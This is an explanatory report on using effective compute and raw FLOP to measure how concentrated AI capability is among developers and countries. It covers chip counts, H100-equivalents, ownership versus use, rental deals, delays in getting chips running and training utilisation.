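# Effective compute and raw FLOP as measures of concentrated AI capability

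## What effective compute means and what a share of compute is meant to show

Effective compute measures the computing behind an AI model, adjusted for how good the developer's methods are. It multiplies raw compute, the number of arithmetic operations the hardware performs, by an efficiency factor, so a developer who gets more out of each operation scores higher. Analysts want this adjustment because they often treat a company's or country's share of the world's AI chips as its share of AI capability.

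Chip counts alone can't show whether two developers have equal capability. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and Google DeepMind about 1.58 million. The gap is 10 percent, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. If DeepMind's algorithms and data got 15 percent more out of each chip than OpenAI's, DeepMind would have more effective compute. If OpenAI's got twice as much out of each chip as DeepMind's, OpenAI would lead by more than two to one. Estimating this difference in efficiency from outside the companies is the hard part of any conversion to effective compute.

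### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training a language model means running text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations to produce a prediction and about four more to work out the correction, which gives the usual rule:

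training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Running the finished model, or inference, takes only the two operations per parameter for each token, but the developer must repeat them for every token of every answer. With enough users, the total becomes large. On Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development.

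Compute became a stand-in for capability because of scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's size and training data to how well it predicts text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this version:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, while the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to past training runs. Since compute is about 6ND, a larger compute budget allows a larger N, a larger D or both, and the error falls smoothly but slowly, because each further step down takes a multiple of the previous compute.

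H100-equivalents (H100e) account for differences in speed between chips by weighting each chip by its peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. It uses the 16-bit figure for chips with no 8-bit mode. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The weighting is crude, and Epoch AI cautions that different chips have different strengths and weaknesses. H100e also measures speed, whereas FLOP measures work done, so converting between them requires the running time and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that goes into useful model computation.

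### A curve that shifts left

For a fixed method, a model's performance improves as its training compute increases. A better algorithm or a cleaner dataset lets a model reach each level of performance with less compute. On a graph of performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, this shifts the whole curve left, and the size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain.

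Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this into a procedure. They designed it for improvements that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it works for any improvement. An evaluator trains a model with compute C, once without the improvement and once with it, and records both scores. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute that the unimproved method would need to reach the higher score.

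Epoch AI's newsletter defines effective compute as the efficiency gain times the training compute. Suppose an older method scores 50 percent on a test with 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten points more for every tenfold increase in compute. A newer method scores 60 percent with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The older method would need 10²⁵ FLOP for that score, so the efficiency gain is 5 and the newer run's effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the number of operations it performed. The older method is the reference algorithm here, and a figure for effective compute can't be interpreted unless its author says which reference algorithm was used.

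A developer with twice its rival's effective compute does not have a model twice as good. On this invented test, the older method would have scored 53 percent with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so five times the effective compute adds only seven points.

The gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training that taught OpenAI's InstructGPT to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. The gain depends on the chosen level of performance too. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* gives an example from image recognition in which the time for the required compute to halve differs by a factor of ten between performance thresholds. The same essay notes that scaling the old method up to match the new one gives the same answer as scaling the new one down to match the old only if the curve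 relating performance to compute has shifted in parallel.

This way of measuring progress in neural networks goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The two OpenAI researchers measured how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in image recognition. They retrained a series of later designs, mostly from public code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1 percent, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-run trend in hardware, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same years.

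Hernandez and Brown also gave an early definition of effective compute. It was the compute needed to reach the results of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". By 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency had improved 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, and their headline figure of 44 was also sensitive to small choices. It would have been 30 if AlexNet's original training had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, which would have lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

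### What cancels out of a share

OpenAI's summary of that work compares the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. The comparison is apt and shows why the adjustment can be useless for shares. Correcting for inflation matters when comparing incomes across years, but it doesn't change what fraction of today's money each person holds.

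Write Cᵢ for developer i's raw compute and mᵢ for its efficiency multiplier. Its share of effective compute is

Sᵢ = mᵢCᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼCⱼ

If every developer has the same multiplier, it cancels, and Sᵢ is just the raw share. Two developers with equal hardware who both enjoy a 44-fold gain still hold half each. Only differences in efficiency between them can make the raw share misleading. To see by how much, split each multiplier into a part g that everyone has and a part rᵢ specific to the developer. The g drops out, leaving

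effective share = raw share × rᵢ / r̄

where r̄ is the average of all the r's, weighted by raw compute. With equal hardware and one developer twice as efficient, the split is 67 to 33. A developer with 10 percent of the compute and three times everyone else's efficiency has an effective share of 25 percent.

A developer's share of effective compute doesn't depend on how fast software improves, as long as all developers improve at the same rate. That rate is disputed. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The choice of reference algorithm also has little effect on shares, since an older reference raises every developer's multiplier by the same factor.

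It also means that many published efficiency rates don't help correct a share. Ho and colleagues multiply parameter count (N) and dataset size (D) by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year and depend on nothing else, so two developers who train models in the same year get the same multiplier. Epoch AI's newsletter, discussing a model built on that assumption, concedes that equal software quality across labs is "clearly false".

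Calculating a developer's share of effective compute requires an estimate that separates efficiency gains common to all developers from the developer's own. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made such an estimate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, calculated each one's training compute by the 6ND rule, and fitted scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. In their fit, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so they can express any other effect as the increase in compute that would have produced it. Shared progress over the period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. In addition, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft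 got 60.5 times as much.

The 7.5 cancels out when calculating a share, but the developer factors don't. Still, it would be wrong to multiply Microsoft's chip count by 26 before comparing it with DeepSeek's, because a factor that a company achieved on small models may be a poor guide to what it would get from its whole stock of chips. Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that developers of smaller models have higher factors, and a 41-fold spread in efficiency between models after allowing for developer and release period. Among the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance.

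A method that everyone knows can still change shares of effective compute if its benefit grows with the size of the training run, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports for much of the progress it measured. Shared progress also cancels out only when comparing shares at a single date. It still has its full effect on when a small group could afford to train a model as capable as today's best.

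### Three things a share may stand for

Compute is worth tracking partly because outsiders can observe it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and talent. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and their specifications are published. A large training run needs thousands of them in a data centre with a heavy power supply, which is expensive and hard to hide. Only one developer can use a chip at a time, and very few firms can make advanced chips. A published algorithm, by contrast, can be copied for free without leaving any trace that outsiders can see.

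That ease of copying is a point in favour of raw share, because whatever everyone copies becomes part of the common multiplier. But Sastry and colleagues also expected the leading companies to share less about their algorithms.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States has about 75 percent of the AI supercomputer performance in the paper's dataset. The fear is that such leads reinforce themselves. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, ties a continent's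 compute to its ability to build advanced AI, deploy it, profit from it and keep geopolitical leverage. Such arguments rely heavily on one number, the share of compute, which may stand for any of three things.

**Capacity to train** is the amount of effective compute a developer could put into training models. A chip share comes closest to measuring this, but it still needs adjusting, because Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

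**Capability achieved** is how well the existing models perform. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, while the United States kept far more chips and better ones. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, counts 79 Chinese and 68 American releases among 164 frontier models in 2025, so output can be much more even than hardware. This is weak evidence of parity, because a count of releases doesn't show which models were best. The deeper difficulty is that capability can't be added up the way chips can, since no number of mediocre models makes one good one. It is more natural to ask how far one developer's best model trails another's than what share of capability each has.

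**Power over others** depends on what rivals lack. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* attributes the danger to exclusive access to the most advanced systems and to the number of copies, perhaps millions, that could work for one person. Inference compute limits the number of copies, but a developer's share of compute doesn't determine whether its access is exclusive. A developer with a huge share of chips and equally capable competitors may have less of this power than one with a modest share and a model that nobody can match.

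Effective compute is most directly relevant to the capacity to train models. An analyst also needs a scaling law and an examination of actual models to assess capability, and facts about access and inference to assess power.

### The steps of the estimate

For a single developer over a given period, the calculation is a chain of multiplications:

effective training compute = H100e × peak speed of an H100 × fraction of capacity used for training × utilisation × time × efficiency multiplier

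Errors multiply along with everything else. Three factors that are each too high by a factor of two give a result eight times too high, unless the same error affects every developer and cancels. In order, the work goes like this:

1. Count the chips, convert them to H100e, and assign them to the developers that use them, who often don't own them.
2. Remove the capacity that is not available for training, such as chips still in transit, without power or busy serving users. Apply utilisation and running time to get raw training compute in FLOP.
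3. Estimate each developer's software efficiency against one reference algorithm, using published models and experiments that retrain old and new methods side by side.
4. Allow for data that rivals cannot get, including user feedback and training environments, without counting again what the efficiency estimate already contains.
5. Work out how quickly the other developers catch up with an efficiency gain, because a lead that lasts three months deserves a smaller correction than one that lasts two years.
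6. Add the training that follows the main run, and treat the running of models separately where the question is about deployment or power.
7. Multiply, divide by the total, and report the share as a range.
8. Compare the result with the models that the developers produced. If a developer with a small estimated share keeps matching the leaders, one of the earlier steps may be wrong, or the developer may be training on the leaders' outputs.

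## Counting chips and deciding whose they are

Chip makers seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell, so estimates of the world's stock usually start from financial data. Epoch AI divides each maker's AI chip revenue by average chip prices to estimate how many chips it sold, then compares the result with the counts that companies and industry analysts release. This method gave a world stock of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

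Splitting that stock among its buyers is harder because Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, doesn't publish its sales by customer. It says only that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to attribute revenue to named customers. Bloomberg's analysts, for instance, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data centres accounted for 88 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, and Microsoft presumably bought little else from Nvidia, so its share of data-centre sales was 19/0.88, a little over 21 percent.

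Big buyers also pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each of their dollars buys

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With half the market and a 10 percent discount, that is 6 percent more chips than their spending alone would suggest.

Estimates of a company's chip purchases can be checked against its capital spending. Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller fraction of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13 percent. The correction is sensible, but it is a judgement, as are many of the figures below.

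The common scale is also a choice. H100e measures peak speed, but running a model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures the same stock by how well it can run AI agents, and finds that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year in which peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100's. A Russian account of the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), puts Blackwell at 73 percent of the world's capacity for running agents and 50 percent of its peak arithmetic. A developer with mostly Blackwell chips therefore has a larger share of the world's capacity for running agents than of its peak arithmetic. The newer index is less settled, though. In a test with one large model, a top Blackwell chip delivered about half the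 predicted output. Peak speed is the natural scale for training compute, which is a count of operations.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100e

OpenAI rents its chips, so chip makers' sales figures don't show how many it uses. It has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into numbers of chips.

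Converting power into a chip count depends on what the power figure covers. A data centre powers its chips, the servers and networking around them, and the cooling for the building. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, and its method implies that only 12 GW would go to the chips. For OpenAI, it gives a 90 percent probability that the disclosed figures mean IT power, which includes servers and networking but not cooling. If they mean power for the whole facility, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e.

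A server with H100s draws 1,275 watts per chip, and other IT equipment adds about 14 percent, for a total of roughly 1,450 watts. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis and counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100s or about 480 GB200s (1,210 H100e). The H100 figure is close to the one implied by the accounts of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In 2024 CoreWeave added 290 megawatts and 197,000 chips, nearly all of the H100's generation, which works out to 1,472 watts per chip.

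The last ingredient is the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that it keeps its older chips and that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. Dividing the resulting estimates by the disclosed power shows how much the mix matters:

| Period | Power added | H100e added | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | 0.2 GW | 0.10 million | about 515 |
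| 2024 | 0.4 GW | 0.28 million | about 710 |
| 2025 | 1.3 GW | 1.36 million | about 1,040 |
| Total | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | about 920 |

An analyst who applied the 2024 rate to all 1.9 GW would get only 1.3 million H100e. The same effect can reverse the ranking of two sites. On Epoch AI's list of data centres, the Amazon campus that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest by power, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, has less power, at 946 megawatts, but the most compute, at 1.1 million H100e.

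Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e for OpenAI. A separate estimate, which divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by hourly rental prices, is 1.64 million. The two estimates agree closely, though for the end of 2024 the spending method gives about a third more than the power method. Both probably leave out the servers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as 25 percent.

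### Owners and users

Epoch AI keeps one dataset of who owns AI chips and another of who uses them. A rented chip counts as the cloud company's in the first and the developer's in the second. In May 2026 Epoch AI had only rough usage figures for most developers, which it warned were more tentative than its usual data: probably over 1 million H100e for Anthropic, 0.6 to 0.7 million for xAI, and slightly under half of Google's total for DeepMind. In September it replaced them with the medians and ranges below, in millions of H100e at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company xAI, renamed after SpaceX acquired it.

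| Developer | Owned by the developer or its parent | Used by the developer | 90% range for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

By ownership Google is far ahead and OpenAI barely registers. By use, OpenAI may be first.

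Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and DeepMind's part of it is largely guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that 69 percent of Google's chips were already running, which leaves 3.42 million H100e. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, without making clear whether she was counting chips, power or dollars. The cloud half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models, and Epoch AI puts DeepMind's part of it at 35 percent. In the other half DeepMind competes with advertising, search and many other products, and Epoch AI gives it 57 percent. The result is

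3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

DeepMind could plausibly have had from a third to two thirds of Google's compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes about 40 percent of Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone. That estimate is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud, because the half Google keeps must also run DeepMind's consumer products and Google's other services.

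Meta owned about 10 percent of the world total and needs much of it for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's chips are split about evenly between recommenders and the AI lab, based partly on off-hand remarks in a podcast, and calls its own range "vibe-sy".

The figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap. Anthropic has since filed to go public, but the filing doesn't settle the matter. It gives spending on compute but not gigawatts or a breakdown by chip type, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

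### The Colossus 1 rental

A rental deal can quickly change who uses chips without changing who owns them. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre in Memphis. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists its capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 280,000 H100e. Applied to the figures for the end of 2025, the deal would raise Anthropic from 1.19 to 1.47 million H100e and cut SpaceXAI from 0.62 to 0.34 million. Anthropic's lead over SpaceXAI would grow from about two to one to more than four to one.

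SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time, so its lab's compute did not fall by that much. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites held about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, with about 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI. SpaceX has also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October 2026, even though Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company.

There are two accounts of why SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. If Bloomberg is right, the site's 280,000 H100e were worth less to SpaceX than to Anthropic, a difference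 that a chip count would not show.

The lease also limits how far Anthropic can rely on the chips. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). Anthropic may yet lease more capacity, since the contract's maximum value in its filing is $84.5 billion, about twice the total of the monthly fees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The rented chips should count in full toward an estimate of what Anthropic could train this quarter, but should be assigned to SpaceX in an estimate of who would control them in a lasting dispute.

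### A share of what?

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were about 9 percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's May estimate was higher, at 10 to 15 percent, because it divided by only the chips in operation. That total is about 16 million H100e if chips take three months to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI had 28 percent of the compute held by the five developers in the table, whose medians add up to 6.1 million H100e.

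The five-developer total is the better denominator for comparing the leading labs with each other. The whole stock is better for judging how much compute a lab could still buy or rent. Much of that stock does other work, such as recommending content, generating images, supporting biology and robotics, or running models from smaller developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only American developers, so a lab's share of the world frontier would be somewhat lower than its share of the five-developer total.

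In May, Epoch AI judged that the five together probably had less than half of the operating stock. Its September medians for the five add up to 38 percent of the stock if the total is 16 million, or 51 percent if it is 12 million. But a longer wait between sale and use would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, so "probably under half" still looks right for that date.

Anthropic may be closing the gap with OpenAI in compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold. If their chip fleets grew at those rates throughout 2026, Anthropic would go from 68 percent of OpenAI's compute to about 91 percent. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also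 by You, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year, so both companies are probably taking a larger share of the total.

### American and Chinese shares

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third. *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States hosts more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute and that its share is growing. The American share is higher when counted by ownership. The five largest owners hold 71 percent, and adding SpaceX and CoreWeave brings the total to about 78 percent. Some of these companies' data centres are abroad.

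China's share is much less certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* placed China second, with about 15 percent of the performance in its dataset. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers have officially bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia since 2022, only 2 percent of the world's stock. It estimates that smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025, in breach of American export controls. Official purchases and smuggled chips together make up 3.5 to 10 percent of the world's stock, before counting any chips from Huawei, the main Chinese maker. The world total already includes the smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded their sale, but the sales records list them under smaller buyers outside China.

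There is no comparable revenue figure for Huawei, so Epoch AI relies on analysts and press reports. It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese companies and assumes that Huawei sold every AI chip it made, an assumption that may be wrong.

Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres outside China, which American rules still allowed in early 2026. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers. Epoch AI credits such chips to the cloud company in its ownership figures, so when a Chinese developer trains a model on Oracle's hardware, that compute counts towards the American share.

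## From installed chips to usable training compute

A million H100e running continuously at their peak 16-bit speed for a year would perform about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. No developer gets close to that in training. Some of its chips are not yet installed, the running ones spend much of their time waiting for data, and many serve users instead of training models. A loss that reduces everyone's compute by the same fraction doesn't change anyone's share, just as a common efficiency gain doesn't. It therefore matters both how large each loss is and whether it falls more heavily on some developers or countries than on others.

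### Chips that are not running yet

Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million were running, on Epoch AI's assumption of a delay of one or two quarters. A short delay costs this much because the stock is growing so fast. If the stock multiplies by g each year and the delay is t years, then

operating fraction = g^(−t)

The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so a three-month delay leaves 76 percent of it running and a six-month delay leaves 58 percent. In an industry growing 20 percent a year, a three-month delay would leave more than 95 percent running.

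The best evidence on the delay comes from CoreWeave, which said in May 2025 that it started earning money from hardware about three months after receiving it. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company has the chips, for instance when Nvidia sells to a server manufacturer. In those cases, the delay between the sale and the cloud company earning money from the chips is longer than CoreWeave's figure.

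A delay in getting chips running hardly changes shares of compute if it is the same for everyone. After a one-quarter delay, a developer whose stock quadruples every year has 71 percent of it running, against 76 percent for the world. Discounting for the delay twice causes a larger error. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI is based on power capacity, so it already leaves out most chips in warehouses, while the figure for Google's total is based on sales and still needs the discount. Even the power-based figures may slightly overstate the number of chips running because, as SemiAnalysis notes, a data centre can be operational before its chips are.

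Limited electricity is one reason for the delay. The industry uses the term "dark GPUs" for chips that a company has bought but can't switch on or fully use (Singh, 2026, *What are dark GPUs*). Business Insider saw internal Amazon emails from August 2026 that forecast $5 billion of Nvidia racks arriving that month and about $3 billion a month afterwards, while some Amazon data centres lacked the power to run them. At least one Amazon team had no clear plan for getting its racks out of storage, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions that this doesn't show that all the incoming racks are idle. Amazon says keeping finished hardware near its destination is good practice.

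Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described the same problem earlier. TechRadar reported him as saying that Microsoft has chips it can't plug in, but the fuller quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella* is conditional: a company that can't build fast enough near power "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". He did say that his problem at the time was a lack of powered buildings. Neither account gives the number of idle chips.

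The largest estimate comes from Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI build-out, who said in September 2026 that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips across the industry were in storage or without power. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending in 2026 to approach $1 trillion a year, so Zitron's figure is about one quarter's spending on chips and buildings together. A delay of one or two quarters would leave roughly that many chips idle, so subtracting both the delay and the idle chips would count largely the same chips twice.

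The delay may be getting longer. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* cites a Bloomberg report that only 5 GW of the 12 to 16 GW planned for the year was under construction. If the shortage persists, it will shift shares of usable compute toward developers whose landlords have spare power, because they can start using their chips sooner.

### Utilisation and the case of Llama 3.1

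The next discount, for chips that are running, is utilisation, measured here as model FLOP utilisation (MFU). MFU is the number of operations the model mathematically requires divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak in the same time. A chip can run all day and still have an MFU of 40 percent, because moving data and repeating earlier work take time but don't count towards the required operations.

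Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a large model it released in 2024, to calculate the figure from outside. Its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, and the model card gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time. The 6ND rule gives the useful work:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An H100's peak is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so in those hours the chips could have performed

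(3.084 × 10⁷ hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For Llama 3.1 405B, the 6ND estimate of training compute is 35 percent of what the GPUs could have performed at peak speed over the hours listed on the model card. Meta's paper, "The Llama 3 Herd of Models," reports 38 to 43 percent utilization while the run was going. Interruptions explain part of the gap, and the model card's hours may include work after the main training, which the 6ND estimate leaves out.

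Later evidence is more limited, and most of it points to lower utilization. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for the main training of recent Chinese models. They lowered this range because those developers used the H800, an H100 variant for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but, they say, slower memory and links. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, their main text assumes 5 to 20 percent and their appendix 1 to 10 percent. This large difference matters more as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

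The lowest reported utilisation for a big developer is SpaceXAI's, at about 11 percent on a stock of around 500,000 Nvidia chips. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* attributes the figure to a person who saw an internal memo. A researcher at a rival called it appallingly low, but said most competitors found it hard to get past 40 percent.

A difference that large would change a developer's share of usable compute. SpaceXAI had 10 percent of the five leading American developers' compute at the end of 2025. If it ran at 11 percent utilization while the other four ran at 35, its share of the useful operations would be a little over 3 percent. That estimate is probably too low. The 11 percent seems to be an average across all of SpaceXAI's chips over several weeks, including quiet periods when researchers study results between jobs, whereas Llama's 35 percent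 describes a single long run. A fair comparison needs the same kind of average for every developer. The memo's figure is also a snapshot, and better software could raise it without new chips.

### Where the missing two thirds goes

Memory accounts for some of the gap between a chip's peak and actual training throughput. A chip can multiply numbers faster than its memory can deliver them, so steps that do little arithmetic on each number leave the arithmetic units idle. Memory capacity is also a constraint. In a common training setup, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, which hold the parameter itself, its gradient and the running averages used to update it. For Llama 3.1 405B that comes to 6.5 terabytes, enough to fill 81 H100s before storing any intermediate results. Developers therefore spread a model over many chips. They also discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed,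 which saves memory but adds operations that model FLOP utilization (MFU) doesn't include.

Spreading the model across chips makes the links between them critical. Chips usually work on different parts of a batch of text and must combine their corrections before the next step can begin, so they all have to wait for the slowest chip or link. If a developer split a run of Llama's size between two sites that each held a full copy of the model, each site would have to send the other 810 gigabytes of corrections per step, at two bytes per parameter. That would take about 6.5 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits per second, whereas Llama's own steps took only about six seconds at full size. Without techniques such as sending corrections while the next calculation runs, or synchronising less often, the link would roughly double the length of the run.

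Distance between sites therefore limits some developers more than others. SemiAnalysis called SpaceX's Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in full operation, but treated Google separately because of its skill at training across several data centres. For a company without that skill, the largest well-connected site limits the size of one run, however many chips it has elsewhere. The other chips can still run experiments and serve users. Mixed hardware also reduces usable training compute, since newer chips finish early and sit idle until older ones finish. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and about 30,000 GB200s, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that this mix made the site poorly suited to training SpaceXAI's Grok models. Anthropic could use it for inference, where chips work in small groups that don't have to be synchronised with each other.

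A much-repeated figure for time lost to networks comes from Ciena, which sells network equipment. In City AM's *Half of AI’s most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert*, a Ciena executive claims that chips spend half their time waiting for data, even in highly optimised data centres. Llama's figures are compatible with long waits, but they include every kind of loss, so they can't confirm that network delays alone take up half the time. Halving a compute estimate for network delays after applying an MFU of 35 percent would count those delays twice, because the 35 percent already includes them.

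Failures reduce usable compute less than their frequency suggests. Over 54 days of Llama's training, on up to 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, most of them due to hardware. Training made progress more than 90 percent of the time because the developers saved the model's state often and restarted quickly. With ten times as many chips and the same failure rate for each, an interruption would come about every 18 minutes, so larger runs need better recovery to keep the same share of productive time.

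Nvidia claims that data centres may put as little as 60 percent of their power into actual AI work, with failures and restarts among the causes of a further 10 percent loss (Cawley, 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*). Nvidia has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells systems meant to reduce such waste, and a share of power isn't a share of training time. Still, the 10 percent loss is of the same order as the loss Meta measured.

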